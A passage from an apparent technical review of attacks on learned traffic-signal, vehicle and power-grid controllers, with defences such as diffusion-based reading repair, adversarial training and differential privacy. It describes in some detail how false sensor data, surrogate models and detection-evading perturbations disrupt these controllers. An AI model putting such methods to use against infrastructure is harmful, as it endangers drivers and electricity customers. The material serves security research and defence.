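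The attacker trains a surrogate on two recorded runs to predict the controller's next phase. The surrogate is right 79% of the time, compared with 99% for one that sees all four approaches. Before each decision, the attacker uses projected gradient ascent on the surrogate to find the false queue lengths most likely to change the phase. The limit is 10 or 20 extra cars on each of the approach's two lanes. The table shows the average waiting time in seconds.

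| Attack | 10 false cars per lane | 20 false cars per lane |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Random number of extra cars | 9.8 | 16.2 |
| Surrogate that sees one approach | 15.4 | 27.2 |
| Surrogate that sees all approaches | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Always the maximum | 17.5 | 28.4 |
| Only at supposedly critical moments | 5.2 | 5.3 |

An attacker who always reported the maximum did at least as much damage as one with a surrogate. Knowing the network's weights hardly helped either. In separate runs with ten false cars per lane, an attacker who knew the weights but obeyed the same limits raised the wait to 17.0 seconds, compared with 16.4 for an attacker with a surrogate. A copy of the controller helps little because the attacker can only add cars, and adding more is always best. A surrogate does let the attacker interfere at 77% of decisions instead of all of them, and choose between causing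 general delay and gaining green time.

Attacking only at critical moments had no effect on traffic, although well-timed attacks had worked well in Atari games. The method targets decisions where the controller's first and second choices are nearly tied. According to the surrogate, such near-ties occurred at only 4% of steps, and a few extra seconds of green at those moments made no difference. Saleh and colleagues note that the threshold might need adjusting for this controller, so a better-tuned version could do more harm.

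The number of false cars matters much more, probably because the controller still sees the real queues on the other approaches. These get a green light once they grow long enough to outweigh the false queue, which takes longer when the false queue is larger. The same explanation fits the results for different traffic levels. With 20 false cars per lane, waiting rose to 7.1 times its normal level when traffic was 20% lighter than usual, but only 3.2 times when it was 20% heavier.

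The controller in the table was also unusually easy to disrupt. Saleh and colleagues trained five more the same way and attacked them with ten false cars per lane. The average wait across these five rose from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds, and the worst controller's average reached 13.3 seconds.

### Who waits longer

Almost all of the extra delay fell on approaches other than the attacker's. With ten false cars per lane, the average wait on the attacker's approach fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds, while on the other three it rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds. The attacker's approach had a green light 66% of the time instead of 46%. The signal also changed phase less often and lost less time to yellow, so the delay came from giving green to the wrong approach, not from constant switching.

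A driver would gain only half a second from this, but a group that drives through many junctions can gain more. In *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, Qu, Tang and Ma (2021) simulated 493 vehicles on Monaco's road network, where learned controllers ran 30 signals. Thirty of the vehicles colluded, and each could pretend to be as many as ten. They used reinforcement learning to decide how many vehicles to report at each junction, and shared information so that they did not compete for the same green light.

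| Strategy of the colluding vehicles | Their average wait | Other vehicles' average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reports | 15.3 s | 25.3 s |
| Always claim to be ten vehicles | 2.0 s | 37.6 s |
| Learned, coordinated reports | 1.2 s | 40.9 s |

The coordinated group cut its waiting time by 92.5%, but just claiming to be ten vehicles cut it by 87%. The harm to others varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 13 seconds for the learned strategy. On average, the 30 colluding vehicles saved about seven minutes of travel time in total, while the other 463 lost about two hours, or about 18 seconds for every second the group saved.

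The average gain per vehicle shrank as the group grew, because members competed more with each other for green time. This might discourage people from sharing the trick widely, but it would not deter someone who wanted to cause congestion.

Qu and colleagues suggest updating the controller's policy often, since the colluding vehicles need many trips to learn how it responds. They estimate that 1,000 training runs could take at least a year in real life. However, frequent updates would do little against vehicles that always report the maximum, because they don't need to learn anything. Qu and colleagues also suggest stricter certificates, which would counter both strategies by stopping one vehicle from posing as several.

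### The same attack on a controller without a neural network

False vehicle reports can also mislead conventional software. *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal* (Huang, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on I-SIG, a US system that uses an optimization method to calculate signal timings from vehicle messages. The attacker sends messages that describe the movement of cars that do not exist.

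The attacker first copies the control logic from 30 hours of simulated traffic, using decision trees, a simple kind of model built from yes-or-no questions. When the copy ran the junction, delay was only 1.5% higher than with the original. The attacker then uses the copy to find the false reports that most change the planned green times. One false car per attack, reported as approaching very slowly, raised total delay by 19%, and up to ten raised it by 23%.

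These increases are much smaller than those in Cologne, but the difference doesn't show that learned controllers are easier to attack. Waiting time in Cologne started at only 5.3 seconds, so a moderate absolute increase looks large as a percentage. The two studies also used different junctions and measures of delay.

A limit on green time might reduce the damage from a false queue. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, each green had to last between 5 and 30 seconds, with four seconds between phases. If the controller serves every phase, a driver can wait at most about 140 seconds for the next green, whatever the messages contain. The Cologne controller, by contrast, can choose the same phase again every ten seconds, and Saleh and colleagues mention no maximum green time. Nobody seems to have tested such a limit on the Cologne controller.

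### Is a timetable a good fallback?

Switching the signals to a fixed timetable, which ignores all sensors and messages, is an obvious response to a suspected attack, but it would have lengthened waits in Saleh and colleagues' test. The average wait was 38.9 seconds with the timetable and 27.2 seconds with the learned controller under the surrogate attack with 20 false cars per lane. An attacker who could trigger the switch by setting off an alarm would therefore do more harm than by adding false cars.

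A timetable would have helped only in the most extreme case, in which an attacker who knew the controller's weights and could raise or lower every reading on all approaches increased the average wait to 56.4 seconds. Saleh and colleagues do not consider this attack feasible for someone at the roadside.

The comparison also depends on how good the timetable is. In Cologne, drivers waited more than seven times as long under the timetable as they did under the learned controller without an attack. Alsaqabi's Kuwait controller reduced delay by only 46% compared with fixed timing, so an attack that added 85% to its delay would wipe out the advantage. Ten false cars per lane added 190% to the delay in Cologne. A similar increase in Kuwait would make a timetable the better choice.

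Li and colleagues' tests give more reason to keep a timetable ready. The team ran two learned controllers on five traffic datasets from the Chinese cities of Jinan and Hangzhou. The attacks either added random noise to the readings or queried the policy to choose false values, each at two strengths. Without protection, the learned controllers produced longer travel times than a timetable in 53 of 80 combinations. In the worst combination, the average trip took 982 seconds, compared with 496 under the timetable.

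These attacks could alter readings from every direction, which a car on one approach could not do. Their effects show that the Cologne result does not hold for every attack or controller. They also suggest that a neural network can be more sensitive to noise than a simple rule. Random noise alone made the learned controllers perform worse than a timetable in 26 of 40 combinations, while Max Pressure, a handwritten rule, still outperformed the timetable in all 20 of its tests with the same noise.

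The right fallback therefore depends on how much of the sensor data is wrong. If only one approach is suspect, an operator could ignore its data and keep using the rest. If readings from all directions are false, a timetable is safer. To choose between them, the operator needs a measure of traffic that the attacker can't alter, such as travel times from separate cameras.

### Why most false reports cause delay instead of collisions

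A false report can change when a phase runs and for how long, but the Cologne controller can still choose only conflict-free phases. Ordinary signal software then adds the yellow light and enforces any limits on green time. Huang and colleagues explain that separate monitoring units in the signal cabinet protect these settings from false vehicle data.

The conflict monitor checks the power going to the lamps and typically switches the junction to flashing red if it detects two conflicting greens. Drivers then treat the junction as a four-way stop. This prevents the most dangerous signal but delays traffic, and an attacker who can trip the monitor can cause these delays on purpose.

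Delays can also cause harm by holding up ambulances. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, random noise raised the average wait of emergency vehicles from 8 to 25 seconds with a learned controller. With the Max Pressure rule, the average wait fell from 6 seconds to zero. Noise is unlikely to help emergency vehicles, so the simulation probably included too few of them to give a reliable figure.

### Faults in the software below the policy

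The protection against collisions depends on the ordinary control software working as intended. The 17 flaws that Gao and Liu found show it may not. None of the three programs they examined uses a neural network, and two had already run in field tests with live signals. A learned controller would need similar software to turn its choices into signal changes, and that software could have the same kinds of faults.

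| Type of fault | Number | Effects in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Missing permission check | 1 | Signal control stops |
| Unchecked input values | 3 | Crashes, a skipped yellow, or too little time for pedestrians |
| Wrongly applied safety rules | 5 | Conflicting greens, or too short a gap between greens |
| Errors in start-up, phase changes or fault handling | 6 | A skipped yellow, a phase that never gets its turn, or a failed backup that goes unnoticed |
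| Memory errors | 2 | Invalid memory access, with a crash of the backup controller in one case |

An attacker could exploit four of the flaws with only permission to send detector data, which is similar to the access needed to report a false queue. False queues made drivers wait longer in Cologne, but the flaws in the conventional programs could let an attacker stop the controller or, in one case, make two conflicting movements green at the same time. An attacker might therefore do more harm with this access by exploiting ordinary software faults than by misleading a neural network.

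Backup software did not always help. One of the programs runs a second controller to check the first. In one test, the two disagreed at all 83 moments Gao and Liu compared, but the first kept reporting that everything was valid. When they shut down the second controller, the first kept showing green instead of turning all the signals red. Gao and Liu's corrected version turned them red.

A hardware monitor should still catch the conflicting greens, but it could miss other faults. For example, one flaw cut the total pedestrian time from ten seconds to five. A monitor that checks only for conflicting greens would not detect this, and a slow walker could still be in the road when the cars start.

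### Repairing the readings before the controller sees them

Li and colleagues' defence, MDRC, is designed to replace corrupted readings with realistic ones before they reach the controller. It uses a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators. The model is trained to predict the noise added to recorded traffic data. In use, it starts from the suspect readings and removes the predicted noise in several steps, using recent traffic and the last signal phase as context. If a sensor has failed, the model keeps the readings from the other sensors and fills in the missing ones.

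The defence does not change the controller, so it can work with a neural network or a handwritten rule. Li and colleagues train the model on data from several cities so that it can adapt to a new city from as few as 50 to 100 examples.

In the reported tests, average travel time with MDRC was 6.77% lower than with RobustLight, an earlier defence that also uses a diffusion model, when readings were noisy or under attack, and 12.75% lower when sensors were missing. The improvement over no defence was often much larger. In one test with random noise in Hangzhou, the average trip took 971 seconds without protection, 538 with RobustLight and 427 with MDRC. With MDRC, the two learned controllers beat the timetable in all 80 combinations of traffic data, attack and attack strength.

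MDRC's results were less impressive with the Max Pressure rule, which coped well with noise on its own. MDRC made it slightly worse in 5 of 20 tests. MDRC also did worse than RobustLight in one test on a New York network with missing sensors, after training on data from Jinan and Hangzhou.

In the missing-sensor tests, Li and colleagues removed the data from one of the four directions, and the two learned controllers with MDRC still beat the timetable on all five sets of traffic data. This suggests that an operator who knew which approach was sending false reports would do better to estimate its traffic from the other approaches than to switch to a timetable. When data from two directions was missing, the timetable beat the unprotected controllers, including Max Pressure, in all 15 comparisons, and beat the controllers with MDRC in 6 of 15.

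### What the hardware test covered

During its nine-hour trial at a real junction, the control chain delivered a decision in all but 69 of 32,388 one-second cycles (99.79%). It never recommended a phase outside the signal plan. The commercial signal controller handled the timing limits throughout.

This shows that the equipment can work together fast enough, but not that MDRC protects live traffic from an attack. Li and colleagues timed MDRC separately, at about 28 milliseconds, and added that to the 10 milliseconds for the rest of the chain. They tested its accuracy on an hour of recorded data from a real junction, after removing half of the twelve detector channels. MDRC recovered much of the missing pattern, but a test on recorded data could not show any effect on traffic.

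A larger gap is that MDRC does not detect attacks and relies on a separate detector to flag suspect readings. In the simulations, Li and colleagues applied MDRC directly to the attacked readings, in effect assuming that the detector never misses an attack. A real detector might easily miss a false queue, because ten extra cars in a lane can look like ordinary traffic.

Saleh and colleagues suggest checking whether a reported queue grows faster than is physically possible. Cars in one lane usually follow each other at least two seconds apart, so no more than about five should join a queue in ten seconds. A sudden jump of ten cars would fail this check, but a gradual increase might not. They also recommend testing any such defence against attackers who adapt to it.

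### False data in a line of cars

Attacks can cause collisions more directly when software controls the vehicles themselves. In a platoon, several cars follow each other closely and exchange data by radio to brake and accelerate together. *Secure Control of Connected and Autonomous Electrified Vehicles Under Adversarial Cyber-Attacks* (Vyas and Dey, 2025) simulates an attack on a conventionally controlled electric car in a platoon. The attacker adds false values to the acceleration reported by the car in front and to the reading from the sensor that measures the battery's current.

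The first value affects the car almost directly, because the controller adds the reported acceleration to its own command, so the car speeds up when the one in front seems to. A false acceleration of 10 m/s², combined with a current error of 2 amperes, brought the car closer to the one ahead than the safe distance, which could eventually lead to a collision. The simulated car had no separate emergency brake to play the role of a conflict monitor and prevent this.

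Vyas and Dey used a neural network as the defence rather than the target. They trained it with PPO as a second controller that corrects the car's acceleration when its movement or battery readings differ from a model's predictions. It kept a safe distance against false accelerations of up to 15 m/s² or errors of up to 40 amperes in the current. It failed beyond those limits because its own correction could not exceed 10 m/s².

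These attacks were crude. A car accelerating at 10 m/s² would go from zero to 100 km/h in under three seconds, so a simple plausibility check could reject most such reports. The defence also depends on a reliable model of how the car in front is moving that doesn't use that car's messages. Such a model is easier to build in a simulation where the lead car follows a known speed profile than on a road where its driver can brake at any moment.

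## How badly can an attack disrupt energy supply?

Learned controllers run much less of the energy supply than you might expect from the number of studies on them. Most documented field use is in cooling, where a bad decision wastes electricity or makes a building uncomfortable. The more alarming results come from simulated grids.

### Where learned control has left the simulator

The best-documented trials, run with the building-management provider Trane Technologies, used a learned controller to manage cooling in two commercial buildings. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the controller only recommended set points, the target values that conventional controllers then followed. When it had no safe action left, control returned to the fixed rules that normally run the plant. This limits the disruption false readings can cause, although a safety check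 that relies on the same readings might not detect the problem.

*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites energy savings of 14–21% from offline reinforcement learning at a working data centre. Google's better-known 40% cut in cooling energy, announced in 2016, relied on recommendations from neural networks. The economics survey does not count it as reinforcement learning, because no public primary source confirms that a learned policy was in control. The difference matters for security because a network that only predicts efficiency takes no actions. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) also treats such predictive models separately from learned control.

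*LC-Opt* (2025), which presents a simulator for liquid-cooling controllers, proposes deploying them in stages. After tests in simulation and on a physical test rig, a controller would run in "shadow mode", where it receives live data but the software only logs its decisions, so false readings at this stage could not affect the cooling.

*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) compares the two methods for heating and cooling homes. Model predictive control, the conventional method, uses a model of the system to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. The battery controllers in Herford are another field test. Field testing is less advanced in factories. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) found very few studies on real industrial equipment, one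 of them in a research factory.

Learned control has barely reached the grid itself. The grid company in the Chinese province of Jiangsu installed a prototype in its control centre, where it exchanges data with the company's energy management system every five minutes. But in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (2024), a study with the grid operator ISO New England, Shi, Zhang and colleagues wrote that real-world use "remains underexplored".

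### False readings on two test grids

In *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021), Chen, Arnold and colleagues attacked simulated controllers that set the output of generators and batteries to keep voltages and power flows within limits. They used an invented grid with six buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect) and a standard 39-bus test grid with real-world data. Two of the controllers were trained by reinforcement learning, one with PPO and one with A2C, another actor-critic method. The third used model predictive control with a simplified model of the grid.

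The attacker did not know the networks' weights, but could see the grid's readings and query the controller. The attacker raised and lowered one reading at a time to estimate which changes would move the controller's action furthest, then shifted the readings by up to 5% on a normalized scale. This took less than half a second per step. The table shows the average penalty (lower is better) for wasted energy, overloaded lines and bad voltages over 200 tests.

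| Grid and controller | No attack | Random errors | Calculated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 buses, model predictive control | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 6 buses, PPO | 0.13 | 3.11 | 5.91 |
| 6 buses, A2C | 0.31 | 0.76 | 3.06 |
| 39 buses, model predictive control | 1.41 | 1.55 | 2.44 |
| 39 buses, PPO | 2.91 | 1.72 | 15.44 |
| 39 buses, A2C | 1.42 | 2.22 | 8.21 |

On the larger grid, the attack multiplied the learned controllers' penalties by between five and six, while the penalty for model predictive control rose by about 70%. PPO did better on this grid with random errors in its readings than with correct readings, which suggests that its policy was already poor.

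A second attack tried to overload a chosen line. On the six-bus grid, false readings made the PPO controller charge a battery at peak demand, and the line was overloaded for more than eight of 24 hours. On average, model predictive control kept the line about three times as far from its limit as the learned controllers did.

This difference may come more from how the controllers handle limits than from the use of neural networks. Model predictive control can include the line limits directly in its calculation. The learned controllers were penalized for exceeding the limits in training, but nothing stopped them from doing so afterwards. The conventional controller also benefited from a good approximation of the simulated grid, and a real operator's model may be less accurate.

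Chen and colleagues also attacked a learned controller that switches lines. It survived an average of 4.9 steps under attack, compared with 17.9 without one. Even 17.9 steps is very poor for this task, because the best controllers last for hundreds.

### Cutting lines against the best grid controllers

Those stronger controllers came from Learning to Run a Power Network, a competition in which software operates a simulated grid. Every five minutes, the controller can change how lines connect at substations or adjust the generators. A run lasts 864 steps, or three days, unless a blackout ends it sooner.

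Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, attacked the KAIST and PARL agents, two winners from 2020. The attacker disconnected lines instead of falsifying readings, at most once every 50 steps, or about four hours. It could target only about a sixth of the lines, and the researchers excluded any whose loss would cause an immediate blackout. They trained a neural network to choose the line whose loss would most reduce the controller's performance. The table shows the average number of steps before a blackout.

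| How the attacker chose lines | KAIST, 14-bus grid | KAIST, larger grid | PARL, larger grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 813 | 738 | 864 |
| At random | 343 | 55 | 104 |
| At random, favouring heavily loaded lines | 322 | 44 | 155 |
| With a trained network | 160 | 35 | 7 |

The PARL controller lasted the full three days without an attack but only 35 minutes against the trained attacker. On the larger grid, random disconnections harmed KAIST nearly as much as carefully chosen ones. Its main weakness was therefore that it coped poorly with losing any line, which can also happen in a storm.

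The attacker did not need the target's own policy. A network trained to attack KAIST also worked against the controller that came third in one of the competitions, cutting its survival from 451 steps to 98. A network trained against a much weaker controller cut it only to 409. Keeping a policy secret therefore offers little protection if the attacker has another good controller to train against.

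Neither people nor conventional software was tested against the same attacks, so these results do not show that learned controllers perform worse under attack. Grid operators normally plan for the loss of any single line. An attacker who can open circuit breakers can also cut power without involving the controller.

Pan and colleagues then tried adversarial training, which means training a controller under attack. They trained the KAIST controller normally for 100 rounds, then for another 100 while the trained attacker disconnected lines. Afterwards, it ran for the full three days in all ten test scenarios when there was no attack. Against the trained attacker, it lasted 333 steps (about 28 hours), up from 46 (about four hours). Training against random disconnections instead reduced survival against the trained attacker to 24 steps.

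The improvement may not hold against an attacker who adapts. The attacking network stayed fixed while the controller learned to resist it, and Pan and colleagues do not report training a new attacking network against the improved controller. Even against the original one, the improved controller failed well before the three days ended.

### Turning a building's battery against the grid

A load-altering attack changes electricity use at many sites to upset the balance between supply and demand. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) studies whether false readings fed to battery controllers could have this effect. It uses CityLearn, a simulator based on data from Californian homes with solar panels. The controller charges or discharges one building's battery each hour for a year. Its 31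 inputs include weather, prices, solar output and the battery's charge.

They compared three learned controllers. The first used PPO and chose from 20 fixed levels of charging and discharging. The second also used PPO but could choose any value in the range. The third could also choose any value, but used soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from a replay buffer. Without an attack, the first controller reduced electricity consumption to 88% of what it was without a controller.

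Making the controller choose wrong actions did little harm alone. One attack changed about 99% of the first controller's actions, but consumption rose only to 91% because most of the new actions were close to the old ones, such as charging slightly more slowly. The researchers then trained a second network to pick the worst action each hour and falsified the readings to force that action. Consumption rose to 327%, but the false temperatures were off by several degrees every hour, which anyone checking them would notice.

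Their bifurcation method tries to make the battery charge when it should discharge, or the reverse, without aiming for a particular level. For the controller with 20 levels, the attacker compares only the highest-scoring charging level with the highest-scoring discharging level, and looks for a small change that gives the wrong one the higher score.

A controller that can choose any value outputs one number $y$, positive for charging and negative for discharging. The attacker treats this as two competing scores, $(y, -y)$. If $y = 0.3$, the scores are 0.3 and −0.3, and the attack lowers the first and raises the second until the battery discharges. An attack that only tried to move the output away from 0.3 would gain as much from reaching 0.5 as from reaching 0.1, and the battery would still be charging either way.

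The table compares a direct attack with the bifurcation method. Both used the white-box gradient search described earlier and could change each input by up to 0.05, where most inputs range from 0 to 1. A value of 1.00 in the table means the result is the same as with no controller. Ramping measures how sharply demand changes from hour to hour.

| Controller and attack | Consumption | Daily peaks | Ramping | Charging or discharging reversed |
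|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with fixed levels, no attack | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.09 | – |
| PPO with fixed levels, direct | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.16 | 4% |
| PPO with fixed levels, bifurcation | 0.96 | 1.14 | 1.52 | 26% |
| SAC, direct | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 27% |
| SAC, bifurcation | 1.24 | 1.93 | 2.06 | 96% |

Under the strongest of these attacks, the building used 24% more electricity than it would have with no controller, and its daily peaks nearly doubled. The controller with fixed levels was much harder to manipulate, probably because a small change in its scores has no effect unless it gives a different level the highest score. When neither was attacked, this controller performed about as well as SAC.

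### How visible the false readings were

To make the attack harder to detect, Broda-Milian and colleagues reduced the limit to 0.03, left the clock and solar readings unchanged and ruled out impossible values such as negative sunlight. Consumption then rose by 0.085 with SAC, 0.104 with the PPO controller that could choose any value, and only 0.025 with the PPO controller that used fixed levels. If SAC normally reduced consumption to about 0.88 of its level with no controller, the attack raised it to about 0.97, removing most of the saving. Daily peaks rose more, by 0.27.

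A statistical test could not distinguish the year of false readings from the true ones. The two sets differed less than two random halves of the clean data did in every one of 100 trials. However, the same test clearly detected the attack when it compared hourly changes in the readings. The attack calculates each false reading separately, so the sequence is less smooth than real weather.

A real defender would find this harder. The true readings were available for comparison in the test, while a building owner has only past data, which may differ from current readings because of a mild winter or a new electric car. The test also used a full year of readings, whereas a damaging attack might last only a few hours.

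An attacker who had only a surrogate trained on recorded data had to change inputs by about 0.13 to cancel the whole saving from the controller with fixed levels, or by 0.05 to 0.06 for the other two controllers. Changes above 0.03 were statistically detectable. Random errors of up to 0.2 had no significant effect on consumption, whereas random noise badly disrupted traffic signals in Li and colleagues' tests.

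Broda-Milian and colleagues tried adversarial training, in which they alternately trained the controller and an attacker that falsified its readings. The controller then lost less performance under every attack, but used more electricity when nobody attacked. The researchers do not recommend this training for a single building, but think it could make sense for a hydroelectric plant or a very large battery.

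### From one building to the grid

CityLearn does not model the wider grid, so it can't show whether these changes would cause a power cut. Broda-Milian and colleagues cite an earlier simulation of the Polish grid, in which an attacker with good timing could cause cascading failures while controlling less than 5% of total demand. An attack that raises buildings' consumption by about 10% would add 5% to total demand only if those buildings accounted for half of it.

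However, annual consumption understates the danger of a sudden, coordinated change. Suppose that 10,000 home batteries are each discharging at 5 kW when an attacker makes them charge at 5 kW. Demand jumps by 100 MW. If the attack lasts only an hour, it may hardly affect anyone's annual bill. The attacker would need to alter readings in thousands of homes at once, which could be feasible through a flaw shared by every battery of one brand or a break-in at a company that manages the batteries centrally.

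### Voltage control trained under attack

Voltage controllers can affect many customers at once. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, simulated a 123-bus local grid with 20 solar installations. A controller trained with a variant of DQN adjusted the solar inverters, batteries and other voltage equipment once an hour.

The attacker knew the network's weights and could change every voltage reading by up to 0.1. If the readings use the standard scale, on which the intended voltage is 1, this is twice the permitted deviation of 5%, so a voltage of 1 could appear as 0.9, below the lower limit of 0.95. The table shows how often voltages went outside the limits in 50 simulated days.

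| Controller's training | No attack | One-step attack | Repeated search for the worst change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 650 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| Against one-step attacks | Not reported | 0 | 257 |
| Against repeated search | Not reported | 0 | 0 |

The stronger attack caused more than eight times as many violations as normal operation, yet it changed the readings less than the one-step attack did. Only 44% of its changes reached the limit, compared with 92% for the one-step attack.

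Adversarial training seems to work very well here. The controller trained against repeated search had no violations under either attack, and it earned a slightly better reward than the normally trained controller when there was no attack. But the normally trained controller was not very good, with 650 violations in 50 days without an attack, so part of the gain may come from better training in general. The test attacks also had the same form and size as those used in training, so a larger change or a different kind of false reading could still succeed.

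Resisting an attack can also put more strain on equipment. The most robust controller switched devices 8.7 times per hour under the one-step attack, compared with 6.2 under the attack it had trained on. Chung and Zhang did not test a conventional controller, which might also respond badly if every voltage reading could be wrong by 10%.

### From a wrong action to a power cut

A controller's wrong action cuts off customers only if other protections fail or respond by disconnecting something. Suppose false readings make a controller charge a large battery at peak demand, as in the six-bus test. The line to the battery carries too much power and begins to heat up. An operator who sees the alarm can stop the charging or reroute the power.

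If nobody acts in time, a protection relay disconnects the line. Relays detect faults and overloads from their own measurements, without relying on the learned controller. A relay prevents the most dangerous outcome, as a conflict monitor does at a road junction, but disconnecting the line can cut off customers.

Disconnecting one line can also overload others. If three identical parallel lines each carry 60 MW and have a limit of 80 MW, losing one leaves 90 MW on each of the other two. Relays may then disconnect those as well, which can turn a local problem into a cascading blackout.

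A sudden shortage of generation can also cut off customers. When demand exceeds supply, the grid's frequency falls, and automatic equipment disconnects some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. This is called under-frequency load shedding (Broda-Milian, 2024, *The ART of CityLearn*). Voltage problems are usually less abrupt. A voltage slightly outside the 5% limit does not by itself cause a power cut, but equipment may shut down if the deviation is large or lasts too long.

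Most of the simulations stop before customers lose power:

| Study | Furthest effect measured | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Broda-Milian and colleagues | One building's demand | The surrounding grid |
| Chung and Zhang | Voltages outside the limits | Shutdowns and disconnected customers |
| Chen and colleagues, voltage tests | Overloaded lines and bad voltages | Relays and operators' responses |
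| Pan and colleagues | Blackout | Human operators who could intervene |

None of the four studies follows a false reading all the way through relays and operators to a power cut. The study that ends in a blackout starts with lines the attacker has physically disconnected.

### What attackers have done to real energy equipment

Real attackers have used much simpler methods. In December 2015, intruders at three Ukrainian electricity companies opened circuit breakers remotely and left about 225,000 customers without power for several hours. Chen and colleagues mention a demonstration by Idaho National Laboratory in which manipulated relays made a generator lose synchronization with the grid.

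The most detailed recent case is from Poland. On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, describes the attacks as purely destructive.

At the wind and solar farms, the attackers got in through remote-access devices that did not require a second login step. They used default passwords to damage the equipment that connects each site to its grid operator, and at two sites they disabled protection relays. The operators lost contact with the farms and could not control them remotely, but the farms kept generating. CERT Polska concluded that the grid would have remained stable even if all 30 had stopped. At the large heating plant, security software blocked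 a program designed to wipe the computers.

A second heating plant, which serves about 50,000 residents, came closer to an interruption. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the attack from a wind farm through a private mobile network to the plant's control system. After exploring the system for about a week, the attackers stopped several conventional industrial controllers and locked them with a password. This shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system.

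Staff began restoring the plant at about 7:30 a.m., while the attackers were still inside the network. They reset the controllers and reloaded the control programs from backups. The outage was short, and customers kept their heat and electricity.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska attributed the December attacks to a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service. The security companies ESET and Dragos attributed them, with moderate confidence, to a different group.

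The Polish attackers could order the plant's controllers to stop, so they did not need a surrogate model, a gradient or any knowledge of how the plant made its decisions.

None of these reports describes an attack on a learned energy controller in service. This is only mildly reassuring, because few such controllers are in use and an attack on one could be hard to recognize. At the smaller Polish plant, staff first blamed the stopped turbine on a mistake by maintenance contractors. A battery controller that used 10% more electricity than expected would probably attract even less suspicion.

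## Which protections work, and what do they cost?

Differential privacy adds random noise during training. It is the only protection for training records that sets a mathematical limit on what someone can learn about any one record from the finished policy. Secure aggregation hides records only during training.

### What differential privacy promises

For offline training, Rio, Barlier and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat a whole trajectory as one record. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ by one trajectory. The training algorithm $h$ involves chance, so each dataset could produce many different policies. The algorithm is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private if, for every such pair and every set of policies $\Pi$,

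$$P\big(h(D) \in \Pi\big) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P\big(h(D') \in \Pi\big) + \delta.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. The second number, $\delta$, is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails. Rio and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.00001 for 30,000 trajectories.

This limits every possible membership test. Let $\Pi$ be all the policies that would lead a test to answer "this trajectory was in the training data". If the trajectory was used, the chance of getting such a policy is the test's detection rate. If it was not, the chance is the false-positive rate. Therefore

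$$\text{detection rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false-positive rate} + \delta.$$

The table shows the results with $\delta$ close to zero. The values in the last column hold if 1% of the tested trajectories were in the training data.

| ε | Highest detection rate at 1% false positives | Highest detection rate at 0.1% false positives | Highest chance that a positive result is right |
|---|---|---|---|
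| 1 | 2.7% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20% | 2% | 17% |
| 5 | No limit | 15% | 60% |
| 10 | No limit | No limit | 99.6% |

At ε = 5 and 1% false positives, the formula gives a limit of 148%, which rules nothing out. Applying the definition to the test's negative results gives a limit of 99.3%, which is hardly more useful. The limits hold even if the attacker knows every other record or uses a test that nobody has invented yet.

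### Training on a private model of the system

Rio and colleagues' method, PRIMORL, first trains several neural networks to predict how the system will respond to each action and what reward will follow. Each training round has four steps:

1. Select each trajectory with a small probability. With 30,000 trajectories and a probability of 0.1%, about 30 take part.
2. For each selected trajectory, train a copy of the networks on that trajectory alone and record how the weights change.
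3. Shrink any change that exceeds a fixed limit, so that no trajectory has too much influence.
4. Average the changes, add random noise and update the networks.

Every round loses some privacy, and a running total tracks the loss. The policy then trains entirely inside the networks' simulation. Since it never uses the original records, it has the same privacy guarantee as the networks, however long it trains. PRIMORL also subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the networks' predictions are uncertain, because the policy might otherwise learn to exploit their mistakes.

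The table compares PRIMORL's reward with that of MOPO, a similar method without privacy.

| Task | Weaker privacy | Stronger privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 103% (ε = 22.3) | 98% (ε = 5.1) |
| Cart-Pole, keeping the pole upright | 84% (ε = 85.0) | 78% (ε = 8.2) |
| Cart-Pole, swinging the pole up first | 96% (ε = 94.2) | 87% (ε = 17.0) |

Both the losses and the privacy protection are moderate. At ε = 8.2, the formula limits detection only for tests with a false-positive rate below about 0.03%. Rio and colleagues argue that such values can still protect people in practice, because the definition assumes an unusually powerful attacker who sees every intermediate version of the networks. This is plausible, but they did not test it by attacking their own policies. They also did not count the privacy lost by trying different training settings.

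PRIMORL did much worse on Half-Cheetah, the two-legged runner. This task has 17 inputs, one more than the Cologne signal. Even with a noise setting 250 times lower than the lowest in the Cart-Pole tests, reward fell by more than half, and the researchers could not reach a reasonable ε. The dataset was also much smaller, with 2,003 trajectories. More data would help because each trajectory could be used in fewer rounds and the noise would matter less in a larger average. Rio and colleagues estimate that an ε below 1 would need datasets orders of magnitude larger. A utility with a million smart meters might have enough data, but the owner of one office building would not.

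### Why privacy is almost free in simpler problems

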